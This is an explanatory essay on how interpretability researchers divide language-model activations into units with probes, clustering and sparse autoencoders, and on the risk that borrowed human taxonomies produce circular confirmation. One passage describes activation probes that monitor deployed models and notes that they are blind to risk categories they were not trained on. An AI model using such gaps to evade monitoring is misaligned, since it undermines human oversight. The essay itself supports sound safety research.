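# Choosing how finely to divide a neural network's representations, and the risk of confirming human categories

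## How researchers split a network's activity into units they can name

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A large language model turns every input into long lists of unlabelled numbers. To explain these numbers, researchers divide them into parts, give each part a label such as "anger" or "plural noun", and describe the network in terms of the labelled parts. The level of detail they choose can affect what they conclude. Researchers who look for six emotions can form a different picture of the same network than researchers who look for sixty. They often take the number of parts, or the labels themselves, from an existing scheme, such as a psychologist's list of emotions or a grammarian's parts of speech. They then risk recovering that scheme and reporting it as a discovery.

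### Activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes one list of numbers per token, called an activation. In BERT, an early language model from Google, each activation has 768 numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds its output to the list it received. An activation partway up the stack is therefore the sum of the token's starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this sum the residual stream.

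All the methods below treat a list of 768 numbers as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and look for directions in that space or for groups of points that lie close together. Individual neurons, the single entries of the list, would be simpler units, but one neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information" and add that a network's concepts need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Most research still focuses on concepts that people easily understand.

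Any way of splitting activations into units is a decomposition. Its granularity is how finely it divides the material, which depends on how many units there are and how broad each one is. A small example will make this concrete. Take twelve sentences, each about one feeling:

- delight, excitement and pride (pleasant and lively)
- calm, relief and contentment (pleasant and quiet)
- fury, terror and disgust (unpleasant and agitated)
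- sadness, loneliness and boredom (unpleasant and subdued)

Suppose also that six of the sentences are about family and six are about work, with three of each among the pleasant ones. Averaging the activations over each sentence's tokens gives twelve points, one per sentence. Someone sorting the sentences by hand could justify making two, four or twelve piles.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a finished model, which itself stays unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher collects inputs, labels each one by hand or by machine, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Training then finds a list of weights w, as long as the activation x, such that the score

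w · x + b

is high for inputs with the label and low for the rest. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a point lies along it. For whole passages, the simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages w · x over the tokens.

If the researcher labels each of the twelve sentences "pleasant" or "unpleasant", the probe learns one direction. With four or twelve labels, the researcher trains one direction per label and assigns each sentence to the label whose direction gives the highest score. The labels "family" and "work" would produce a different direction, quite possibly just as accurate. The researcher has to choose the label set because the activations don't determine which one to use, and the probe can only assign sentences to labels in that set.

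Accuracy on the training sentences means very little here, because a flat boundary can almost always separate twelve points in 768 dimensions, even if they are labelled by coin flips. So researchers test probes on fresh inputs and compare them with probes trained on random labels. Belinkov (2021) explains a further limit in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review. The probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property from the activations even though the property was constant in the model's training data and so could not help the model with its task.

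### Clustering

Clustering methods need no labels. They group activations by distance alone, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k.

K-means places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own group. At each step it merges two groups, commonly the two whose union adds least to the spread within groups, and it stops when k groups remain. If it instead merges the twelve sentences until they form one group, it produces a tree with divisions at every level of detail, including twelve, four and two groups, and someone still has to choose where to cut it.

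K-means minimises the distance of points from their centres, but we cannot choose k by minimising that distance too. The smallest attainable distance falls as k rises, and reaches zero when each of the twelve sentences has its own group. Choosing k also does not guarantee that the sentences will be grouped by emotion. If the activations differ more by topic than by emotion, k = 2 will separate sentences about family from sentences about work.

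Statisticians have devised rules of thumb for choosing k, the number of groups. The elbow method looks for the point where adding groups stops reducing the distances within groups by much, and the silhouette method compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, tried both on activations for about 210,000 tokens of news text and got no reliable answer from either. They set k to 1,000 by hand, aiming to avoid having many groups with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words.

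The difficulty is older than language models. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that which clusters count as true depends on what the clustering is for, and that researchers "should not hope that the data alone reveals real structure". For example, genetic data can show clusters at the level of families, genera, species and subspecies, so a biologist who wants species has to specify how much similarity makes one. Hennig still thinks observers keep running into some distinctions whatever they would prefer, and he asks researchers to state openly which kind of cluster they were looking for.

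### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text, again without labels. In a standard form, for an activation x of n numbers and a dictionary of m latents:

encoder: f = ReLU(E·x + b)

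decoder: x̂ = D·f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The encoder computes how active each latent is. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so many latents can be off for any given input. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of D) by its activity and adds these up to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes the SAE towards using few latents at once. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one during training, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by lengthening directions and lowering activities. After training, a person or a language model names each latent by looking at the texts on which the latent is most active and describing what they have in common.

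The researcher chooses two settings. One is the dictionary size m, commonly between two and sixteen times n, though Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on a single layer of the small language model GPT-2. The other is λ, which sets how strongly training penalizes activity. Some newer designs replace λ with a cap on the number of active latents, and Barez and colleagues report that caps between 32 and 150 are common.

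Both settings affect which units the SAE learns. Suppose the model represents each of the twelve sentences as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for pleasant or unpleasant and the other for agitated or quiet. An SAE with four latents for feelings could learn "pleasant", "unpleasant", "agitated" and "quiet". Fury would switch on two of these, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. Or the SAE could learn the four combinations, so that fury switches on only "unpleasant and agitated", at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the combinations give a lower loss, even though the model built them from simpler parts.

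Leask and colleagues describe a similar case with three colours and three shapes, where a dictionary of six latents can represent each colour and shape separately, and one of nine can give every coloured shape its own latent. With a larger dictionary, an SAE might likewise give each of the twelve feelings its own latent. Researchers call this replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones feature splitting. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise trying several for the task at hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers need a separate test of whether the SAE has recovered a particular structure.

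### Scoring agreement with human labels

After grouping activations, researchers often want to know how well the groups agree with a human taxonomy, a set of categories chosen before examining the model. The simplest method is to count the clusters that match a category. Dalvi and colleagues count a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens carry that category's tag. By this rule, 30% of their 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the figure rose to 50%, which they take as a sign that BERT has learned the coarser categories. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because merging tags can never lower the count. A cluster that is 90% singular nouns, for example, is also at least 90% nouns. Comparing the 50% with the figure for tags merged at random would make it more informative.

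A longer list of categories has a similar effect. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, also set the threshold at 90% and compared clusters from seven models with a list that ranged from suffixes and capital letters to word meanings. Between 43.6% and 72.4% of clusters matched a category on the list.

Mutual information is a more careful score. It measures how much knowing an item's group reduces uncertainty about its label. Six of the twelve sentences are pleasant and six are unpleasant, so the initial uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. Separating the pleasant sentences from the unpleasant ones removes the whole bit. But so does putting each sentence in its own group, because knowing which sentence it is tells you its label, even though that grouping doesn't show what any of the sentences have in common.

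This bias toward more groups is general. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (2009), Nguyen, Epps and Bailey generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of groups and compared them with a fixed "true" grouping. The average score rose steadily with the number of groups, even after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, so a random division into seven would tend to score higher than a random division into three. Their remedy, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the average score of random groupings with the same number and sizes of groups from the observed score, then divides by the largest possible value of that difference. The adjusted score is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

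The figures below are the results for the twelve sentences, measured against the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant". "Pure" means that no group contains both labels. The calculation uses the average of the uncertainty in the groups and the uncertainty in the labels as its maximum. This follows *FastAMI* (2023), a paper on computing the correction quickly.

| Equal-sized groups | Shared information, pure groups (bits) | Shared information, random groups (bits) | Adjusted score of the pure groups |
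|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The correction rightly rules out the meaningless twelve-way division. But it also lowers the four-way division's score to 0.60, even though that division never crosses the labels' boundaries and just adds a split between fury and boredom. Only a clustering with as many groups as the taxonomy has categories can get a perfect score.

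### Where the settings come from

Researchers comparing a model with a taxonomy have a reason to copy the taxonomy's number of categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 everyday items that psychologists in the 1970s had sorted into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They ran k-means on the representations of these items in more than 40 language models, setting the number of clusters, k, to the human category counts. Every model's clusters matched the human categories better than chance. The average adjusted score was about 0.45 for the models' input representations and about 0.55 at the best layer, and one version of BERT reached 0.60.

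The correction for chance rules out luck as an explanation of those scores, but it takes the number of clusters as given, and here that number came from the psychologists. They did not decide which items k-means would group together, so the agreement is still evidence about the models. But it cannot show that the models divide these items at the human level of detail rather than a coarser or finer one. A probe depends more on human categories, since the researcher supplies the categories as well as their number. An SAE depends on them less at the start, but people may choose its dictionary size, and which latents to report, by whether they can name the result. In all three cases, when the setting comes from human categories, it is unclear how much finding those categories shows about the network.

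The answer matters for AI safety because developers want to use the same tools to monitor models at work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that flag conversations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real-world data unlike their training examples, they averaged above 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also notes that developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor, "risking blind spots if risk-relevant concepts are overlooked". According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), extending its probes from hacking to biological weapons would take new training data, a new policy and new evaluations. Until somebody does that work, the monitor has no category for that danger, just as a probe for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" cannot show whether a sentence is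 about fury or boredom.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for finding concepts nobody has specified in advance, but grants that they may do worse than simpler methods when the concept is already known. Auditors, for example, could use SAEs to search for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs. They would still have to choose a dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries miss information that larger ones capture.

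## Whether a model has a right level of detail

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct level of detail. If it does, copying the number of units from a human list is an error whenever that number differs from the network's; if it doesn't, the number is a matter of convenience. The question is hard to settle partly because "level of detail" covers three things that can change separately.

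### Number, breadth and coverage

Granularity depends on the following quantities:

- The number of units is the cluster count k or the dictionary size m.
- The breadth of a unit is the share of inputs on which it is active.
- Coverage is how much of the information in the activations the units capture between them. For an SAE, the usual measure is reconstruction error.

The twelve sentences show that the number of latents, how narrow each one is, and how much they cover don't always change together. An SAE with four latents could learn either simple feelings, such as "unpleasant", or combinations, such as "unpleasant and agitated". Each simple latent would be active on half of the sentences, while each combination would be active on a quarter. Neither set of four covers whether a sentence is about family or work. Adding two latents for topic would increase the number and the coverage without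 making any existing latent narrower.

In k-means every input belongs to exactly one cluster, so the average breadth is always 1/k. In an SAE the average breadth is the number of latents active at once divided by the dictionary size, so dictionary size alone doesn't determine it. In the smallest of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, about 35 of 768 latents were active on a typical token, so the average latent was active on 4.6% of tokens. In the largest, about 44 of 98,304 were active, or 0.045%. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest dictionary to 1.14 in the largest.

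So coverage rose while average breadth fell a hundredfold. The average could fall because every broad latent split into narrower ones, or because all the broad latents remained and thousands of narrow ones appeared. Much of the dispute is about which of these happens.

### Splitting and composition

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting by the inputs on which latents are active. A broad latent has split if several narrower latents in a larger dictionary together cover roughly the same inputs and barely overlap with each other. In an early example from Anthropic, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry".

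Narrower latents aren't necessarily closer to what the model really uses, as the coloured shapes from the previous section show. Suppose the model represents each object as a colour direction plus a shape direction. A blue square then activates two latents in the dictionary of six but only one in the dictionary of nine. As with the combined feelings, training penalises one latent for a combination less than two for its parts, so it favours the dictionary of nine, even though the dictionary of six matches the directions the model uses.

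By the definition above, "blue" has split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". "Square" has split too, so "blue square" is a piece of both "blue" and "square". The nine latents are narrower than the six but also less basic, since the model made them by adding pairs of the six. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists this as a separate problem called feature composition.

Giving each combination of attributes its own latent quickly increases the number of latents. Four attributes with ten values each would need 40 latents if each value had its own, but 10,000 if each full combination did. Single latents also become worse detectors, because someone who wants to monitor for "blue" has to find every latent for a combination that includes blue and know that they belong together. But a comment under the forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* argues that too much splitting is probably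 better than too little, because researchers can still trace a model's computations through features that a method has cut into smaller pieces.

### The case against a correct level

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity.

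Leask and colleagues test completeness with SAE stitching, which works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. A researcher can add the term for a large SAE's latent to a smaller SAE's sum and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them.

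Trying every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE scored below 0.7. They chose this threshold after looking at which latents reduced the error, and used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. The exact number of novel latents therefore depends on their judgement about where to set the threshold.

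The small GPT-2 dictionaries were missing information altogether, which is a different fault from being too coarse. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had similarity scores of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents expanded the dictionary in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

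Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues followed this up by training meta-SAEs, which are ordinary SAEs trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They used one to rewrite each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

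A language model then read descriptions of a latent's pieces and tried to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the pieces mean something, but the four wrong answers were random latents, so getting the general topic right would often be enough.

The evidence that the pieces are more basic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was rewriting, and the unexplained part of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein. Somebody also chose the meta-SAE's dictionary size, and a different size might give different pieces. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, so they advise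 trying several sizes for each task.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, compared dictionary sizes on one task, making a model forget a fictional author while remembering others. They suppressed the latents most specific to that author, then divided the resulting rise in the model's loss on questions about the author by the rise on questions about the other authors. A higher ratio means the forgetting was more specific to the target author. Going from about 4,000 latents to about 64,000 raised the ratio from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in a Llama model with a billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03, so the best size depended on the model even for a single task.

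There is also a mathematical reason to expect no natural stopping point. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studied the optimal solutions to the standard loss, which penalises total activity. In such a solution, no latent can be active only when some other latent is active. An "algebra" latent therefore can't exist alongside a "math" latent that covers all of mathematics, so hierarchies have to split whether or not the model represents them as hierarchies. Dorrell also shows that as dictionaries get wider, they keep refining their categories until each separate direction in the data has its own latent. The proof concerns dictionaries far wider than anyone trains, but it means that under this loss the amount of data sets the finest level.

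### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a correct list of units after all and that large enough SAEs approach it. They start from a postulate about how a model builds an activation f(x) for an input x:

f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M

The directions a₁ to a_M are the atoms, and each z is the strength of one atom. Strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation, but the atoms must differ enough in direction that one can identify them from their sum.

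Their first theorem adds a condition called richness, which requires the inputs to include every combination of K atoms, at strengths that vary freely. If that holds, no other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly can use fewer units per input. An exact dictionary with fewer units in total must use at least 2K of them for some inputs. Any exact dictionary with the same M and K contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order.

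This is consistent with the coloured shapes, where nine combinations reproduced everything with one unit per object instead of two, because the shapes are not rich. Every blue square has exactly as much blue as square, and nothing is both red and blue. If some squares were pale blue and others deep blue, the blue squares would spread out over a plane, and no single direction could reproduce them all. Much of the disagreement depends on whether real text is varied enough in this sense, which is an empirical question.

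The theorem covers exact, full-size dictionaries, which nobody can train. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for approximate dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that the SAE may use K latents per input, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that each atom sometimes appears without each of the others. Under these conditions, a small SAE recovers the most common atoms, and larger SAEs recover those and more.

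The theorem's guarantee is modest. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, for example, the number of atoms certain to appear grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times larger is certain to include only 10 times as many atoms. SAEs in the paper's simulations recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

Hierarchies need separate treatment because the concept "cat" never appears without the concept "pet". Peng and colleagues prove a version of the principle for this case and illustrate it with three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". What an SAE learns depends on how many latents are available to represent them.

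| Latents available | Directions learned | Is any latent active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | Yes |
| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | No |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | Yes |

On this account, the middle row shows feature splitting. The broad latent disappears as the dictionary grows and comes back when the dictionary grows further. The last row also requires an SAE that can use two latents for one animal. If it can use only one, it will keep the combinations however large the dictionary gets.

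### How the predictions fared

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one built on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, typically for use in search. The team collected about 90 million of these lists from each model and trained SAEs on them with 512 to 131,072 latents, raising the cap on active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

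Their first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Using the 0.7 cosine similarity threshold that Leask and colleagues applied to GPT-2, they found that 73% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE for Google's model had a match in all five larger SAEs. The figure for the Llama-based model was 69%. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory implies. Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters shrank as k rose.

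Elsewhere in the range, only 39% to 49% of the latents in the 32,768-latent SAEs had a match in both larger sizes. If atoms exist, many of the latents in these dictionaries either aren't atoms or are too rare for the next SAE to find reliably.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both texts. With 16,384 latents per SAE, between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of training sets. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Its median match rate was 1% and its highest was 15%. Some of the training sets overlapped, which would raise the match rates for both methods.

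For the third prediction, that large SAEs should recover broad and narrow categories together, they needed to know what the categories were. They took three hierarchies that people had already written down:

- the first letter and first two letters of English words
- the continents and countries of cities
- the classification of species from kingdom down to genus

For each category, they picked the one latent that detected it best on half of the data and scored that latent on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average scores were highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

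As the dictionary grew, a broad latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and then returned, as predicted. In the 512-latent SAE for Google's model, one latent was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the latent closest to the "a" direction was active on only 24% and 34%, and separate latents covered the rest. At 131,072, the broad latent was back, at 95% and 93%. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs the same cap of 128 active latents as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so dictionary size alone is probably not the cause.

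The use of human hierarchies limits what this third test can show, because it scores only categories that people already had. A dictionary of 131,072 latents also has 256 times as many candidates for the best match as one of 512. Scoring on fresh data removes matches that were due to chance, but the larger dictionary is still more likely to contain a latent close to any given category. Testing invented groupings of the same sizes would have shown how much this matters. No SAE of any size reliably detected continents from city names alone, so the researchers put each name into a question asking what continent the city is in. The SAEs therefore detected continents partly because the question asked about them.

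They also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by searching the largest SAE for pairs in which one latent was active on at least 70% of the inputs that activated a narrower one. This gave 114,762 pairs, some of which formed a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. People and a language model named the latents, but the pairs came from the activations.

### How far the two sides really disagree

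Some of the evidence fits both views. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, as the recovery principle also predicts. Both sides agree that small SAEs are incomplete, but it is still an open question whether the list of latents would ever stop changing as dictionaries grow.

The two groups also use similar arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions about which latents are composite. Leask and colleagues broke latents from a large SAE into about four pieces each, found that the pieces resembled latents from small SAEs, and inferred that the large SAE's latents were combinations. Peng and colleagues took a latent from a 4,096-latent SAE that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. They rewrote it as a sum of latents from their largest SAE and inferred that the small SAE's latent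 was the combination. Since the decomposition can go in either direction, writing one latent in terms of others doesn't establish which are composite.

A better test is whether related latents stop resembling each other as SAEs grow. Latents for combinations that share an atom, like "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", should point in similar directions, while latents for the atoms themselves need not. Among latents for words starting with "a", Peng and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The drop supports their view, but it comes from one family of latents in one model, and the cap on active latents also doubled between the two sizes.

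Dorrell's result is compatible with theirs because the losses differ. A penalty on total activity favors a single "pet + cat" latent over separate "pet" and "cat" latents, even when there is room for all three latents. The SAEs in Peng and colleagues' experiments had a cap and no such penalty, so using two latents didn't increase the loss until they reached the cap. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 did have the penalty, and their average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 as the dictionary grew 128-fold. The penalty may be why they split features, but this is hard to confirm because nobody knows the right K for any real model.

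Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that settings other than size and sparsity also matter. A standard SAE for an image model treats each image patch separately, and it often represents one object with several latents that each miss parts of it. The researchers trained SAEs of the same size and sparsity that also took neighbouring patches into account. In one common design, this raised the score for agreement with human labels from 57.5 to 65.4. On artificial data with known concepts, their SAEs recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average, but usually reconstructed the activations less accurately.

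On the artificial data, the SAE with the lower reconstruction error had usually found fewer of the true concepts. Anyone who relies on the recovery principle, inferring from low reconstruction error that an SAE has found the atoms, therefore has reason to be cautious. The result doesn't refute the atomic theory, and it still depends on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

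Peng and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, and no one seems to have published a reply yet. The obvious next experiment, which they suggest, is to repeat the tests on the residual streams of ordinary language models, which Leask and colleagues studied. The theory has decent support in embedding models but is still unproven in the models that most interpretability researchers study. For now, the safer conclusion is that some units recur across many dictionary sizes, but no one has shown that they form a complete list.

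### What this means for borrowing a taxonomy

If Leask and colleagues are right that a model has no level of detail of its own, researchers can take the number of units from a taxonomy as legitimately as from anywhere else, provided the number suits the task. A psychologist who wants to compare a model with 34 human categories can reasonably ask for 34 clusters. But a match between the clusters and the categories would not show that 34 is the model's own level of detail.

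If Peng and colleagues are right, a model has a definite set of units, but no single level of detail is the right one, because "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns" are all in the dictionary at the same time. An SAE with 34 latents would at best find the most common atoms in its training text, which might have nothing to do with furniture or birds. It would more likely find mixtures of atoms. On this theory, one should train the largest SAE the compute budget allows, with a suitable cap, and only then check which human categories are in it.

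That check would still need care, because a dictionary that large contains much more than the categories people would think to look for. The food latents in the largest SAE for Google's model include one for questions about the calories in fast food and another for the small print about percent daily values. A researcher who searched only for the entries in a taxonomy of foods would probably miss both.

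## When finding the expected categories is evidence and when it is circular

Suppose a researcher clusters the twelve sentences at several values of k, keeps k = 4 because those groups come closest to a psychologist's list of four kinds of feeling, and then reports that the model divides feelings into four kinds. The claim may be true, but the researcher would have chosen another value of k if its groups had matched the list better, so the match had little chance of failing. Reporting a match with a taxonomy as a finding is circular confirmation when the taxonomy helped to choose the decomposition.

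### The circularity argument

For any taxonomy T, the argument runs as follows:

1. The researcher chose the granularity to agree with T, or from a range that T suggested.
2. With enough settings to try, some setting would agree with T even if the model were not organised by T.
3. The researcher reports the agreement as evidence that the model is organised by T.

So the match supports the claim less than it seems to.

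A model is organised by T if its activations group by T's categories without anyone supplying labels. This is stronger than T being recoverable, which only requires that a trained probe can predict the categories from the activations. A probe could recover "family" and "work" from the activations for the twelve sentences even if those activations grouped by feeling.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't imply that the model lacks T's categories, or that the match is worthless.

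### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a match. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is organised by T. Let a be the chance of a match if it is, and b the chance of a match if it isn't. After a match, the probability becomes

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The table compares two invented cases, both starting from p = 0.50. In one, the researcher tunes the granularity to T. In the other, the researcher fixes the granularity before testing it on categories that were not used to choose it.

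| Test | Chance of a match if organised by T | Chance of a match if not | Probability after a match | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to T | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Held out | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The tuned search nearly always succeeds, so its success barely changes the probability. The held-out test fails 30% of the time even when the model is organised by T, but passing it is far better evidence for T, because a model organised in some other way would rarely pass. Tuning is still useful when it fails, as the last column shows, because failing to find T after trying hard counts heavily against it.

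A figure as high as 0.80 is easy to reach by trying many settings. Suppose ten settings each have a 10% chance of matching by chance, independently of each other. The probability that none match is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the probability of at least one match is 65%. Even if a model organised by T always produced a match, finding one this way would raise the probability that the model is organised by T only from 0.50 to 0.61. To keep the overall chance of a false match near 10%, the researcher would need a stricter standard, which each setting would meet by chance only about 1% of the time.

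In practice, the settings aren't independent. Clusterings with k = 11 and k = 12 are usually similar, which brings the figure below 65%. But researchers also vary the layer, the distance measure and the threshold for a match, and just three layers, four cluster counts and two distance measures make 24 combinations. To correct for the search, researchers need to know how many combinations they tried, and people forget. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between looking at data and testing it for months, until they lose track of which came first.

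### How the taxonomy gets into the choice

One objection to the first premise is that using the psychologists' cluster counts does not determine what goes in each cluster. In Shani and colleagues' study, k-means could still have grouped robins with chairs. This is a good objection. It shows that circularity comes in degrees, since a match is circular only in the respects that T fixed in advance.

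*Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the philosopher John Worrall's way of separating these respects. A theory often has a core claim and some adjustable values. In the wave theory of light, for example, the core claim is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of sodium light is an adjustable value. If physicists use a pattern of light and dark fringes to calculate that wavelength, the fringes support "light is a wave with this wavelength" only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, if a researcher picks k = 4 because it matches the expected categories, the match supports "the model sorts feelings into four groups" only if there is separate evidence that the model sorts by feeling at all.

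The choice of data can also introduce T before anyone sets k. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods without labels still receive human guidance from the data and from the people who interpret the results. It discusses a kind of SAE that learns from pairs of inputs and provably recovers the concepts that vary between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the SAE can't separate them. The twelve sentences have a similar bias, because someone picked them to express one feeling each, with three sentences per feeling. Clusters by feeling are more likely in such a set than in ordinary text, whatever the value of k.

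### When a match was bound to happen

The philosopher Ronald Giere's view was stricter than the circularity argument. He held that facts used to build a hypothesis give it no support at all, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". On this view, a tuned match would provide no evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the standard reply, from Colin Howson. Suppose you draw many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and count how many are black. You then hypothesize that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in your sample. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though you used them to build it.

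Deborah Mayo traces the error in Giere's reasoning to two meanings of "the fit was assured". It can mean that the hypothesis would have fitted whatever the data were, or that it would have fitted whether it was true or false. Only the second removes the data's support for the hypothesis. For example, the average test score of a class always fits the scores used to calculate it, but a false average would not have fitted them, so the scores still support the calculated average.

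The search therefore fully establishes one claim, "Of the values tried, k = 4 agrees best with T", which is like the class average. It gives poor support to another, "The model is organised by T", because the best of several values might agree fairly well with T even if this claim were false. How often that would happen depends on the search. Mayo's example is a study that compared many infant-training practices, such as weaning and toilet training, with later personality traits. With so many pairs to check, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues similarly that when several explanations of a neural network fit equally well, the risk of finding a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered.

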